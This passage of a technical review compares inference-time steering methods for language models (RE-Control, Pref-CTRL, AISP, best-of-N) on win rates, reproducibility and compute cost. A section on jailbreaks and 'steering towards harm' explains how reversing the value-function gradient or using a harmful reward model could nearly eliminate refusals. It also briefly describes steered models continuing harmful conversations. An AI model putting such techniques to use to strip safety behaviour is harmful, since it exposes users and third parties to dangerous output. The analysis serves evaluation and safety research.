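The reference responses are fairly easy to beat. The unsteered Vicuna-7B already won 57.6% of the time on HH-RLHF, and every method in Ashrafi and colleagues' experiments won more than 80% of the time there with Llama-3.3 as the judge. When two methods both beat the reference, that result doesn't show which is better, but having the judge compare their answers directly would.

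The choice of judge often affects win rates more than the choice of method. For Hermes-3-8B on SHP, RE-Control's win rate was 79.8% when Llama-3.3 was the judge and 60.9% when GPT-5.1 judged the same answers. Two of the three judges are Llama models of the same size, so they may share preferences.

Kong and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. If a judge is wrong at random on 20% of prompts, a true lead of ten points shrinks to six, because errors in both directions partly cancel. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Both papers instruct the judge to reward detail, and neither results table includes answer length, so a method could gain by making the model write more. They also tell the judge not to penalise answers cut off by the 128-token limit, so the win rates provide little evidence on whether steering helps a model finish a long explanation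 well.

Diversity scores detect repetition and coherence scores detect changes of subject, but neither detects false statements. An answer that mostly restates the question can also score well for coherence.

HH-RLHF also mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones, so a high average win rate doesn't show how often the model still complies with the harmful ones, where its answers matter most for safety. In an example that Ashrafi and colleagues chose to illustrate Pref-CTRL's advantage, a mechanic asks for more ways to cheat customers. With RE-Control, the model suggests telling customers they need a new transmission when their car needs only an oil change.

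### Newer models and reasoning

The main experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 with seven or eight billion parameters. The gains may be smaller on stronger models, which tend to write fewer poor answers for steering to improve. In Dang and colleagues' tests, RE-Control raised the judge's quality score by less for Qwen-7B than for Vicuna-7B on both datasets, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence because it compares only two models.

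The closest test on a newer reasoning model is Karnik and Bansal's experiment with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. They measured only offensive language, so their results are no evidence that RE-Control improves the model's reasoning or general helpfulness.

Related work has moved to mathematics, where answers can be checked without the reward model. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) uses a reward model and gradient steps in a latent space during generation, without RE-Control's value function. With the Qwen-2.5-7B base model, it solved 71.0% of the problems in MATH-500 and seven of the 30 competition problems in AIME24 (23.3%). These were the highest scores among the frozen-weight methods tested, and the paper describes them as competitive with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that used 35,000 training examples. One more solved problem would raise the AIME24 score by 3.3 points. On MATH-500,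 where the sampling margin is about ±4 points, the instruction-tuned version of the same model reached 80.4% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 55.8%.

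## Transfer to new prompts and repeated experiments

Most of the gains measured so far come from test prompts in the same datasets that supplied the training prompts. Whether the gains hold elsewhere depends on three kinds of robustness. A method is robust to new prompts if it still helps with requests unlike those in its training data. It is robust to settings and models if other researchers get similar results with other models, step sizes and code. It is robust to attack if it still works when someone deliberately writes prompts to defeat it.

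### Harmful questions from another dataset

Kong and colleagues tested RE-Control on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions, using the value functions they had trained on HH-RLHF. The questions have no reference answers, so GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the base model's. RE-Control had the highest win rate on both Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B.

Every method in this test also had the added instruction to be helpful and polite, so a win over the base model reflects both the instruction and the edits. On HH-RLHF, the instruction alone raised Vicuna-7B's win rate by 8 points. Only the ranking of the methods gives evidence about the edits, because all of the methods had the instruction. As on HH-RLHF, the win rate also doesn't show how many answers were harmless.

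Kong and colleagues used GPT-4 because they expected the reward model to be inaccurate on unfamiliar data. But the value function was trained on that reward model's scores, so it should be inaccurate there too. It may have helped anyway because HH-RLHF and HarmfulQA are fairly similar. HH-RLHF contains many harmful requests, and a refusal that gets a high reward there would probably be a good answer to a HarmfulQA question.

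### PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar

Ashrafi and colleagues ran a similar test on two datasets without retraining the value functions. PKU-SafeRLHF covers 19 categories of harm, and Nectar contains prompts from many sources, with responses that several language models wrote and GPT-4 ranked. Each cell gives two win rates against the dataset's preferred response, the first judged by Llama-3.3-70B and the second by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

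| Training data | Test data | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81 / 73 | 83 / 75 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 78 / 65 | 80 / 67 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | 30.67 / 33.67 | 32.33 / 35.67 |

Pref-CTRL leads by about two points throughout, which Ashrafi and colleagues present as better generalisation, but the lead is small given the likely number of test prompts. They describe samples of 1,000 prompts from each dataset, but a win rate of 30.67% isn't possible with 1,000 prompts. All four Nectar figures are consistent with 300 prompts, which would make Pref-CTRL's lead five wins with one judge and six with the other. The margin of error on such a difference is about ±7.5 points. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the margin is about ±4 points with 1,000 prompts. All eight PKU-SafeRLHF win rates are whole percentages, which could be due to rounding or to a sample of only 100, in which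 case the margin would be more than ±10 points. The lead is consistent, but the two judges rated the same answers, so there are only three separate experiments. If the methods were equally good, Pref-CTRL would still come out ahead in all three about one time in eight.

The results also don't include a win rate for the unsteered model, so we can't tell whether steering transferred. If the unsteered model won 70% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF, RE-Control's 81% would be an 11-point gain, and Pref-CTRL would add a modest two points more. If the unsteered model won 82%, RE-Control would have made the answers slightly worse. The low win rates on Nectar don't show that steering failed there, because a top-ranked response from a group of language models is probably harder to beat than the preferred response in PKU-SafeRLHF.

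In the table, the value functions trained on SHP, which consists mostly of harmless questions, did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than those trained on HH-RLHF, by 3 points with one judge and 8 with the other. The same gap appears with both methods. This is hard to explain if the value function carries over what it learned about safety. The gap could be due to chance if the sample was small. Otherwise, it suggests that the win rates depended more on general helpfulness, or on how strongly each value function steered, than on recognising harm.

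### Step sizes and reward scales

Ashrafi and colleagues varied Pref-CTRL's step size and number of updates for Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF. The average reward was highest at a step size of about 0.5 and at 100 updates. It changed little near those values but fell beyond them. They conclude that the settings don't drastically affect performance and that Pref-CTRL's improvements come mainly from its new losses.

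The curves support only part of this. They cover only Pref-CTRL, so they can't show that the losses caused its lead over RE-Control. They also plot only average reward, measured by the same reward model that supplied the training scores. In the original RE-Control experiments, diversity and coherence scores revealed that strong steering had ruined the text.

Good settings also differ between experiments. Kong and colleagues used between 30 and 200 updates per token, depending on the model and dataset. Ashrafi and colleagues used 100 throughout but doubled the step size for SHP, citing its greater complexity. They warn that the best settings may vary by domain.

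One reason is that the length of an edit depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward is ten times as large, the value function's predictions and gradients are too, and the same step size gives an edit ten times as long. In the earlier example with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Maybe", one update with a step size of 0.5 raised the probability of "Sorry" from 0.24 to 0.39. With rewards ten times as large, the same update would raise it to 0.97.

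This may explain a failure Kanai and colleagues recorded when they ran RE-Control as a baseline. They trained its value functions on scores from either UltraRM or a second reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. The table gives the diversity and coherence of the steered answers on HH-RLHF.

| Model | Diversity: UltraRM | Eurus | Coherence: UltraRM | Eurus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.781 | 0.282 | 0.619 | 0.084 |
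| Vicuna-7B | 0.798 | 0.072 | 0.611 | 0.031 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.347 | 0.00003 | 0.393 | 0.025 |

With Eurus, the text collapsed on all three models. Kanai and colleagues note that the two reward models use different scales. For their own method, they searched penalty strengths from 0.1 to 0.7 with UltraRM and from 60 to 480 with Eurus, which suggests that Eurus scores are several hundred times as large. For RE-Control, they tuned the value function's learning rate but kept the original code's other settings. If those included the step size, the edits could have been far too long. However, the same combination didn't collapse on SHP, where diversity stayed between 0.79 and 0.86, so scale can't be the whole explanation. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation before training would be an easy way to test whether scale contributed.

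### One method, very different scores

The three papers all tested RE-Control on SHP and scored the answers with UltraRM, so their average rewards should be comparable.

| Experiment | Vicuna-7B: reward | Diversity | Coherence | Llama-3-8B: reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, unsteered | −5.68 | 0.845 | 0.657 | −4.64 | 0.878 | 0.672 |
| Kong and colleagues, RE-Control | −5.38 | 0.849 | 0.652 | −4.39 | 0.883 | 0.669 |
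| Ashrafi and colleagues, RE-Control | −2.65 | 0.76 | 0.65 | – | – | – |
| Kanai and colleagues, RE-Control | −5.67 | 0.843 | 0.654 | −9.28 | 0.836 | 0.559 |

In the original experiments, steering raised the reward by 0.30 for Vicuna-7B and 0.25 for Llama-3-8B. Rewards differ between papers by up to twenty times as much. Kanai and colleagues' steered Llama-3-8B scored 4.6 points below the original paper's *unsteered* model.

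Each paper drew its own 1,000 test prompts from SHP. For the average rewards of two random samples this size to differ by 3 points, individual rewards would need a standard deviation of more than 30 points, which is implausible when even badly degraded text averages between −10 and −14. Chance could more easily explain the 0.29-point gap between the original Vicuna-7B result and the one from Kanai and colleagues, which requires a standard deviation of only about 3. Ashrafi and colleagues released their test prompts, so other researchers can test whether the choice of prompts explains the differences.

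**Response length.** Ashrafi and colleagues allowed 256 tokens per answer, while the other two papers allowed 128. A longer limit leaves fewer answers unfinished, and UltraRM may also favour detail. This would explain why every method they tested with Vicuna-7B on SHP, including DPO, scored as high as −2.9 to −2.3. The longer limit also fits their lower diversity, since longer texts repeat more phrases. But length can't explain everything, because on HH-RLHF, RE-Control with Vicuna-7B scored lower on UltraRM in their experiment (−5.41) than in that of Kanai and colleagues (−4.43). Cutting the saved 256-token answers to 128 tokens and scoring them again would test the effect of length directly. The model writes from left to right, so the shortened answers are exactly what it would have written under the lower limit.

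The two papers may have used different versions of Llama-3-8B. Kong and colleagues used the Instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Kanai and colleagues write only "Llama-3-8B", which is also the name of the version without that training. A model that merely continues text would often answer a Reddit question badly, and would score low with or without steering. The scores for other models fit this explanation. Both papers used the same version of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and got similar scores. Gemma3-4B, which also comes in versions with and without instruction training, scored −9.97. Running both versions of Llama-3-8B without steering would show whether the explanation is right. The original paper is similarly ambiguous about Falcon-7B, because it names the instruction-trained version but links to the version without that training.

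A poorly chosen step size could have left the models almost unsteered. Kanai and colleagues' reward for Vicuna-7B is within 0.01 of the unsteered reward in the original paper. In a separate run on 100 SHP prompts, apparently with Llama-3-8B, they measured a KL divergence of 0.172 per response between RE-Control and the base model, at an average reward of −9.30. RE-Control barely changed the model's output distribution in that run, since even best-of-2 sampling can have a divergence of up to 0.19.

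This measurement also makes it unlikely that the edits caused the low score. Pinsker's inequality, which uses KL divergence to bound total variation distance, implies that edits this small could have changed at most about 29% of responses. Those responses would have had to lose about 16 points each to lower the average from −4.64 to −9.30. The divergence estimate is rough because it uses one response per prompt, but the unsteered model in this experiment probably scored about −9 too. The result therefore doesn't show that RE-Control makes Llama-3-8B worse, and it provides no evidence that the original gain is repeatable.

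Average rewards can differ a lot between experiments in the same paper. On HH-RLHF with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM, Kanai and colleagues report −5.07 for the best of 512 responses and −2.62 for the best of 1,024. If rewards follow a normal distribution, doubling the number of responses raises the expected maximum by only about 0.2 standard deviations, so something other than the number of samples must have differed between the two experiments.

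Differences in code may also contribute to the gaps. Kanai and colleagues found that RE-Control's public code didn't apply the HH-RLHF preprocessing that removes the dataset's own answers from the prompts and adds speaker labels, so they added it. Ashrafi and colleagues also used the public code, though the prompts they print look correctly prepared. The missing preprocessing affects only HH-RLHF, so it can't explain the gaps on SHP.

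The easiest improvement would be for every paper to report the unsteered model's results under its own conditions. Readers could then compare the gain from steering across papers, even if the absolute rewards differed. Repeated runs would help too. Kanai and colleagues ran each method three times, and most of RE-Control's averages on SHP varied by less than 0.05 between runs. Kong and colleagues give no error bars, citing the amount of computation required.

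### Jailbreaks and longer conversations

Harmful questions are a weak test of robustness to attack, because nobody wrote them to defeat the method. None of the three papers tests jailbreak prompts, and Karnik and Bansal say that their experiments with BRT-Align don't cover them either. These experiments therefore give little basis for calling value-guided editing a defence against attackers.

Edits probably have little effect when the model is already almost certain of its next token. If a jailbreak raised the probability of "Sure" to 0.999 and left "Sorry" with 0.001, the four updates in the earlier example would raise "Sorry" to only about 0.02. Stronger edits could overcome this, but they would also damage ordinary answers more. An attacker could also look for wording that makes the value function overrate harmful answers, so that steering would push the model towards them.

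There is also little evidence on longer conversations. Ashrafi and colleagues say that their experiments focus on single-turn prompts and that long dialogues may need further adaptation. Some of the HH-RLHF prompts they print do include earlier turns, in which the assistant has already gone along with a harmful request. In one, the user asks for help finding work as a mafia enforcer. With RE-Control, the model agrees to do some research and recommends going to the gym, while with Pref-CTRL it refuses. In another, the assistant has already advised the user on poisoning a boss. With RE-Control, the model criticises the user's plan but suggests a more effective one, while with Pref-CTRL it advises against violence.

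These examples were chosen to show Pref-CTRL's advantage, so we can't tell from them how often either method fails. They do show that RE-Control can continue a harmful conversation instead of ending it, which makes sense because the edits don't change the stored keys and values of the earlier turns. A real attacker would also adapt each message to the steered model's last reply, which a fixed conversation from a dataset can't test.

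### Steering towards harm

The method raises whatever score the value function predicts, so someone with a reward model that prefers harmful answers could use it to train a value function in the usual way and steer the language model towards those answers. Kong and colleagues warn that the value function's training must not involve "negative goals", although they state in their submission checklist that the paper poses no risks that would require safeguards on release.

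A crude version needs no new training, because subtracting the gradient instead of adding it lowers the predicted reward. In the example with three tokens, reversing the four updates gives the control signal $(1, -2)$. This raises the probability of "Sure" from 0.67 to 0.96 and cuts that of "Sorry" from 0.24 to 0.02, so a model that sometimes refused would almost never refuse. If the reward also measures helpfulness, reversing the gradient would tend to make answers less useful as well as more harmful.

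Kanai and colleagues raise the same concern about AISP, which searches for control signals by sampling and needs no value function. They note that malicious users could use an unsuitable reward model to make a language model more aggressive, but consider this risk common to machine learning in general.

Both methods require access to hidden states, so an outsider could use them only on a model with open weights. That person could also fine-tune the model to remove its safety training, which limits the extra risk from steering. Anyone who runs the model can also remove protective steering by leaving out the value function, because the original weights are unchanged.

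## Inference cost and the comparison with reranking

RE-Control runs its value network dozens of times for every token it generates, while best-of-N generates many complete responses and returns one. Any comparison between them therefore depends on how much computation each may use. Kong and colleagues did not include best-of-N in their baselines, although it needs only the reward model they already had. Later papers included it, but none compared the two methods using equal computation.

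### Operations per token

A forward pass through a network takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Each RE-Control update also needs a backward pass to find the gradient, which takes about the same number of operations because the weights don't change. The value network for Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF has 34 million weights, so each update takes about 0.13 billion operations and thirty updates take about 4 billion. A forward pass through Vicuna-7B takes about 13.5 billion operations per token, so steering should add about 30%.

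The estimates below apply the same calculation to the other experiments. Beside them are the times Kong and colleagues measured with a batch size of 32, meaning the GPU generated 32 responses at once.

| Model and dataset | Updates | Estimated extra operations | Unsteered (hours) | RE-Control (hours) | Measured extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 30 | 30% | 0.60 | 0.85 | 42% |
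| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 200 | 100% | 0.67 | 1.93 | 188% |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 50 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 30 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 62% |

In every setting, steering took longer than the operation counts suggest. The timings are rough. On Falcon-7B, for example, adding a fixed vector took 0.56 hours while the unsteered model took 0.67, even though adding the vector requires slightly more work. But noise of that size can't explain the whole gap between the measured times for steering and the operation counts.

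Most of the extra time probably comes from the software, so better code could cut it considerably. If the SHP times cover the 1,000 test prompts, the GPU processed 32 batches of up to 128 tokens, or about 4,100 positions. The extra 0.08 hours is then 70 milliseconds per position, or 1.4 milliseconds for each of Vicuna-7B's 50 updates. The A100 used in these experiments should need less than 0.1 milliseconds per update to read the value network's weights and do the arithmetic. The extra time was the same for Llama-3-8B, which had a value network of the same size but only 30 updates per token.

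### Why batch size matters

The updates for one token have to run one after another because each starts from the state the last one produced. Each update also takes some fixed time to start its calculations and read the weights, whether the batch contains one response or 32. In a batch of 32, the responses share the fixed time of all thirty updates, so the extra time per response can fall to as little as 1/32 of what it is with a batch of one.

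At a batch size of 32, RE-Control takes 42% to 188% longer than the unsteered model in Kong and colleagues' measurements, although they report that the difference becomes "negligible". It looks negligible in their chart because the scale extends beyond 40 hours to fit guided decoding. Batching also speeds up the language model's forward pass, so a gap that shrinks in hours may remain large as a percentage.

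Batching doesn't shorten the wait for a single answer. The thirty updates still have to finish before each token appears, however many other responses the GPU is generating at the same time.

### Guided decoding without batching

Kong and colleagues write that guided decoding is 20 times slower than RE-Control. In their results the gap is larger, from 25 times on Falcon-7B to 106 times for the reward-model version on SHP. But the guided-decoding code couldn't generate responses in batches, so they timed it generating one response at a time and RE-Control generating 32 at once.

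The gap is smaller when measured in operations. To score ten candidate tokens with RE-Control's value function, guided decoding has to run the language model once for each candidate, which takes about 135 billion operations per generated token. RE-Control needs about 17.5 billion, including the language model's own pass, so guided decoding takes about eight times as many. The difference in waiting time could be even smaller, because a GPU can process all ten candidates together.

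Controlled Decoding's original scorer avoids this work by computing values for all tokens at once. According to *MAVIS* (2025), a paper on balancing several objectives during generation, many methods save time by using the value model only between chunks of several tokens.

In the fairest speed test in the original paper, Kong and colleagues ran RE-Control and guided decoding without batching, varying the number of updates in RE-Control and the number of candidates in guided decoding. When each method took about 155 minutes, RE-Control had a win rate of 75% and guided decoding 62%. If GPT-4 judged 300 prompts, as in the main experiments, the margin of error on this difference is about ±7 points. RE-Control's advantage over this implementation of guided decoding therefore doesn't depend on batching, though a faster implementation could have tried more candidates in the same time.

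### Dropping the per-token optimisation

Egbuna, Gaur and colleagues (2025) avoided repeated updates in *Amortized Latent Steering* by computing a steering direction for mathematics in advance. They collected hidden states from correct and incorrect solutions to 1,500 problems and subtracted the average incorrect state from the average correct one to get a vector $v$. While the model writes, their method compares each hidden state with $v$ using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the similarity is below 0.1, the method adds $\alpha v$ to the state. This addition happened at about 30% of tokens and required no gradients.

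LatentSeek optimises hidden states separately for every problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct took 47.0 seconds per problem with LatentSeek and 5.2 seconds with the stored vector. Its accuracy was 75.4% with LatentSeek, 91.0% with the stored vector and 76.0% without steering.

However, the model also scored 91.0% when $\alpha$ was zero, a setting that adds nothing to the hidden state. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 76.0% with $\alpha$ at zero, while the unsteered model scored 91.0%. Something other than the vector must have differed between these runs, so the jump on MATH-500 is not evidence for steering. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method lowered accuracy on both datasets when the model reasoned in free text, from 52.0% to 44.8% on MATH-500 and from 54.0% to 51.4% on GSM8K.

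Adding a stored vector is faster because it takes almost no computation, but the vector can't adapt to the context. A network trained to predict RE-Control's final control signal from the hidden state would still adapt, and it could replace thirty updates with one forward pass of roughly 0.1 billion operations. However, any errors in the value function that produced its training signals would carry over to the network.

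### The cost of training

RE-Control also needs computation before it can steer. The language model first has to answer every training prompt. At the speed measured on SHP, 0.13 hours per 1,000 prompts, answering all 349,000 SHP prompts would take about 45 hours.

A pre-logit state with 4,096 components takes up 8,192 bytes at half precision, so storing the hidden states for 128-token responses takes up to 169 GB for HH-RLHF and 366 GB for SHP. Making 100 training passes over the HH-RLHF states takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which is close to the number needed to generate the responses.

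By a rough estimate, preparing the value network for HH-RLHF, including its training data, takes about half as many operations as the DPO run that Kong and colleagues used for comparison. The estimate assumes that a prompt and response together have 250 tokens. Generating the responses takes about $5.4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, and scoring them with a reward model of the same size takes about as many. Training the value network brings the total to about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$. The DPO run trained for 10,000 steps and needed about $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations if each step covered 16 preference pairs, as the paper's settings imply.

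On this estimate, RE-Control needs about half as much training computation as DPO with low-rank adapters, a smaller saving than one would expect from the size of the value network. It may not save any time, because generating responses token by token uses a GPU less efficiently than training on finished text. RE-Control more clearly saves memory, because it never sends gradients through the language model. Pref-CTRL saves less computation than RE-Control, because the language model also has to process the preferred and rejected responses in every training pair.

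Changing the reward requires repeating only the scoring and the value network's training. The old responses and hidden states remain valid because they came from the unsteered model. In this example, the repeated steps take about two thirds of the original compute.

### AISP: steering by sampling complete responses

Kanai and colleagues designed AISP (adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits) to avoid this training. Like RE-Control, it adds control signals to the pre-logit state, but it finds them by trying random signals and checking which lead to high-scoring responses.

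For each prompt, AISP keeps an average control signal $\hat{u}_t$ for every position in the response, initially zero, and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw $n$ random sequences of control signals. Each signal $v_t^i$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\hat{u}_t$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every component.
2. Write one response with each sequence, choosing the most likely token at every position after adding the signal.
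3. Score the complete responses with the reward model.
4. Give each sequence a weight $w_i$ that grows exponentially with its reward, and replace $\hat{u}_t$ with the weighted average $\sum_i w_i v_t^i$.
5. Repeat these steps $\kappa$ times, then return the highest-scoring response from any round.

The weights are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp\big(r_i/\lambda - c_i\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(r_j/\lambda - c_j\big)}, \qquad c_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{\sigma^2} \sum_t \hat{u}_t^\top v_t^i$$

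The first term favours high rewards, and the second pulls the average signal back towards zero.

In the toy model with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Maybe", suppose AISP draws the signals $(0.4, -0.2)$, $(-0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.2, 0.4)$. The most likely words are then "Sure", "Sorry" and "Sure", with rewards of 2, 6 and 2. With $\lambda = 2$, the second signal gets a weight of 0.79 and the others 0.11 each. The new average, $(-0.45, 0.65)$, already makes "Sorry" the most likely word. The second round searches around this average.

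AISP uses the same ideal solution as PPO and DPO but applies it to sequences of random signals instead of responses, multiplying the probability of each sequence by $\exp(r/\lambda)$. The resulting distribution cannot be sampled directly, but the normal distribution closest to it has the same mean, which the weighted average in step 4 estimates.

#### Best-of-N as a special case

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the sequence with the highest reward. If AISP also stops after one round, it returns the best of $n$ responses. Kanai and colleagues prove this equivalence and describe AISP as a generalisation of best-of-N. AISP's candidates vary because of noise in the pre-logit state instead of random choices among tokens. This made little difference with Llama-3-8B on SHP, where best-of-1,024 scored −2.30 with noisy states and −2.38 with ordinary sampling.

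#### A weak penalty

AISP's KL penalty measures how far the distribution of control signals has moved. For normal distributions with equal variance, it equals $\sum_t \lVert \hat{u}_t \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so it is another penalty on squared length, which is a poor guide to how much the text changes. Kanai and colleagues also weakened the penalty by setting $\alpha$ between 0.999 and 0.99999. Setting it to 1 would remove the second term in the weights.

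They chose these settings by reward, which moved the model further than necessary. On 100 SHP prompts, the setting they selected for Llama-3-8B had a KL divergence of 90.6 from the original model and a reward of −2.13. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 1.0 cut the divergence to 19.3 and left the reward almost unchanged at −2.12. Best-of-1,024 has a divergence of at most 5.9.

### One response against 1,024

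Kanai and colleagues compared AISP with best-of-N and RE-Control on 1,000 prompts from each dataset. AISP generated 1,024 responses, 32 in each of 32 rounds, and best-of-N generated the same number. The researchers used UltraRM to choose responses in one set of experiments and Eurus in another, but computed the final scores with UltraRM in both. The table gives RE-Control's results with a value function trained on UltraRM.

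| Model and dataset | RE-Control | Best-of-1,024, chosen by UltraRM | AISP, guided by UltraRM | Best-of-1,024, chosen by Eurus | AISP, guided by Eurus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | −9.28 | −2.38 | −1.39 | −6.42 | −6.17 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | −5.67 | −1.78 | −1.46 | −3.83 | −3.72 |
| Gemma3-4B, SHP | −9.97 | −3.43 | −2.39 | −6.45 | −5.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | −7.54 | −2.62 | −2.45 | −5.02 | −4.96 |
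| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | −4.43 | −3.08 | −2.86 | −3.71 | −3.65 |
| Gemma3-4B, HH-RLHF | −9.00 | −2.60 | −2.18 | −4.82 | −4.80 |

Both search methods scored far above RE-Control, but RE-Control generated only one response per prompt. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) notes that sampling N responses multiplies inference compute by N. Best-of-N also has to score every response. UltraRM has 13 billion parameters, so scoring a response takes about twice as many operations as generating it with a seven-billion-parameter model. Best-of-1,024 therefore takes about as much compute as generating 3,000 unsteered responses, compared with about 1.3 for RE-Control with thirty updates. Kanai and colleagues' RE-Control runs also seem to have barely steered the model, so the gap in the table mostly measures what 1,024 attempts can achieve.

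#### How many samples is RE-Control worth?

If the rewards of different responses to the same prompt follow a normal distribution, best-of-N should need only two samples to match RE-Control with Vicuna-7B on SHP. Under that assumption, the best of 1,024 responses should score about 3.25 standard deviations above the average, and the best of two about 0.56. Vicuna-7B averaged −5.68 without steering in the original RE-Control experiments and −1.78 with best-of-1,024 here. That gain of 3.9 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.2, so best-of-2 should gain about 0.7 points, compared with 0.30 for RE-Control in the same setting.

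This estimate suggests that two samples could raise the reward by more than RE-Control does, though it combines two experiments and real rewards won't be exactly normal. Two samples would still take more computation than RE-Control, about six times the operations of one unsteered response when UltraRM scores them. Reward may also be an incomplete measure of RE-Control's benefit, because its win rates as judged by GPT-4 rose much more than its small reward gains would suggest. Nobody has reported a GPT-4-judged win rate for best-of-2 under the same conditions.

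#### AISP's lead over best-of-N

AISP and best-of-N used the same number of responses, so their comparison is much fairer. AISP beat ordinary best-of-N in every row of the table. Its average lead was 0.53 points when UltraRM both guided the search and scored the results, but only 0.20 when Eurus guided it. Such a drop would be expected if part of the gain came from exploiting the particular reward model.

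The difference was also smaller when GPT-4 judged the answers. On SHP with Llama-3-8B and UltraRM, AISP's reward was 0.99 points higher, which should mean people prefer its answers 73% of the time. AISP won 51.3% of the GPT-4 comparisons and best-of-N won 42.0%, with the rest drawn, so AISP won only 55% of those that weren't draws. Across all twelve combinations of language model, dataset and reward model, AISP had more wins than best-of-N in nine, fewer in one and the same number in two. Each combination covered only 100 prompts, with three trials.

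AISP also needs a large budget to outscore best-of-N. In its early rounds it scored lower, because it had not yet found a good region to search. With 512 responses instead of 1,024, it scored higher than best-of-N in seven of the twelve combinations, lower in three and equal in two.

AISP also scored higher than best-of-N on tests with checkable answers, but both differences are within the margin of sampling error. Llama-3-8B solved 67.5% of GSM8K problems with AISP and 66.0% with best-of-N. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it solved 41.4% with AISP and 34.1% with best-of-N.

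#### Time and parallel hardware

AISP's own calculations add little time. On one A100, generating and scoring 32 responses of 128 tokens took 7.75 seconds with AISP and 7.68 seconds with best-of-N. But AISP's rounds have to run in order, so 32 rounds take about four minutes however many GPUs are available. Best-of-N can spread its 1,024 responses over 32 GPUs and finish in about eight seconds.

When many prompts are queued, AISP can process several at once, with fewer responses per prompt in each round. Kanai and colleagues ran four prompts together for four rounds, with eight responses per prompt in each round, for a total of 32 per prompt. This took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-32, mainly because each batch had to wait for its longest prompt. Grouping prompts of similar length reduced the time to 7.38 seconds. This makes the method practical for processing a dataset,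 but a user who needs one answer still has to wait for every round.

### Pref-CTRL against best-of-N

Ashrafi and colleagues compared Pref-CTRL with best-of-N for Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF. The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses and includes the RE-Control and DPO results from the same setting.

| Method | Llama-3.3 | DeepSeek | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 85.3 | 78.9 | 72.1 |
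| RE-Control | 85.5 | 84.0 | 73.1 |
| Pref-CTRL | 85.7 | 84.3 | 73.6 |
| DPO | 86.8 | 78.7 | 75.8 |

Pref-CTRL beat best-of-N with all three judges, but the result is hard to interpret because Ashrafi and colleagues don't state N. Beating the best of 64 responses with one response would be far more impressive than beating the best of two. They don't report running times either. By operation count, 100 updates per token take nearly as much computation as a forward pass through Hermes-3-8B, so generating one response with Pref-CTRL takes slightly less computation than generating two without it.

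Only the 5.4-point lead with the DeepSeek judge exceeds the sampling margin of about four points. DeepSeek was also the only judge to rank both value-guided methods above DPO, so the lead may be specific to that judge. RE-Control had almost the same lead over best-of-N as Pref-CTRL did, so training on preferences explains little of the lead.

### What a fair test would hold equal

A fair comparison would give each method the same language model, reward model, prompts and length limit, and tune each on the same validation prompts. It would plot quality against total computation, including the reward model's, with best-of-N at N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The N = 1 point is the unsteered model, which several published comparisons lack. Waiting time needs a separate plot because parallel hardware shortens it for best-of-N but not for RE-Control's updates.

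Output quality should be rated by people or by a judge that was not used in the search. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), three language models each generated 512 responses to every GSM8K test problem, and a reward model selected among them. As N, the number of responses to select from, grew, the reward model's score kept rising but accuracy peaked and then fell, so the largest N would have looked best on reward alone.

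The test should also combine the two approaches by having RE-Control generate a few responses and the reward model pick one. In experiments with Plug and Play Language Models, editing and reranking together did better than either alone. Reranking would also catch some of the value function's errors.

### When each method fits

RE-Control can show each token as soon as it is chosen. Best-of-N has to write and score every response before it can show any text, which took nearly eight seconds for 32 short responses on one GPU. RE-Control also needs the reward model only for training, whereas best-of-N needs it available during inference, which takes about 26 GB of memory for UltraRM at half precision.

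If users can wait and spare GPUs are available to generate many responses in parallel, best-of-N is the natural first choice. It needs no training or access to hidden states, and it stays close to the original model. Memory limits how many responses can be generated at once, because the keys and values for a 128-token response from a typical seven-billion-parameter model take up 67 MB, or 69 GB for 1,024 responses. RE-Control's three-layer value network takes up only as much memory as one such response. With a budget of about a thousand responses, AISP and MISVO may find better ones, though both move the model further from its original behaviour.

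Best-of-N and AISP can use a new reward model immediately. RE-Control has to score its training responses again and train a new value function before it can use one, so it suits a reward that doesn't change often.

Fine-tuning takes more computation at first, but the adapters can be merged into the weights, after which the model runs at its original speed. In the example above, DPO needed about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ more training operations than RE-Control, and RE-Control adds about $5 \times 10^{11}$ operations to each 128-token answer. DPO therefore uses less total computation than RE-Control after about three million answers. It uses less than best-of-16 with a seven-billion-parameter reward model after about 60,000 answers, which a popular service could generate within a day.
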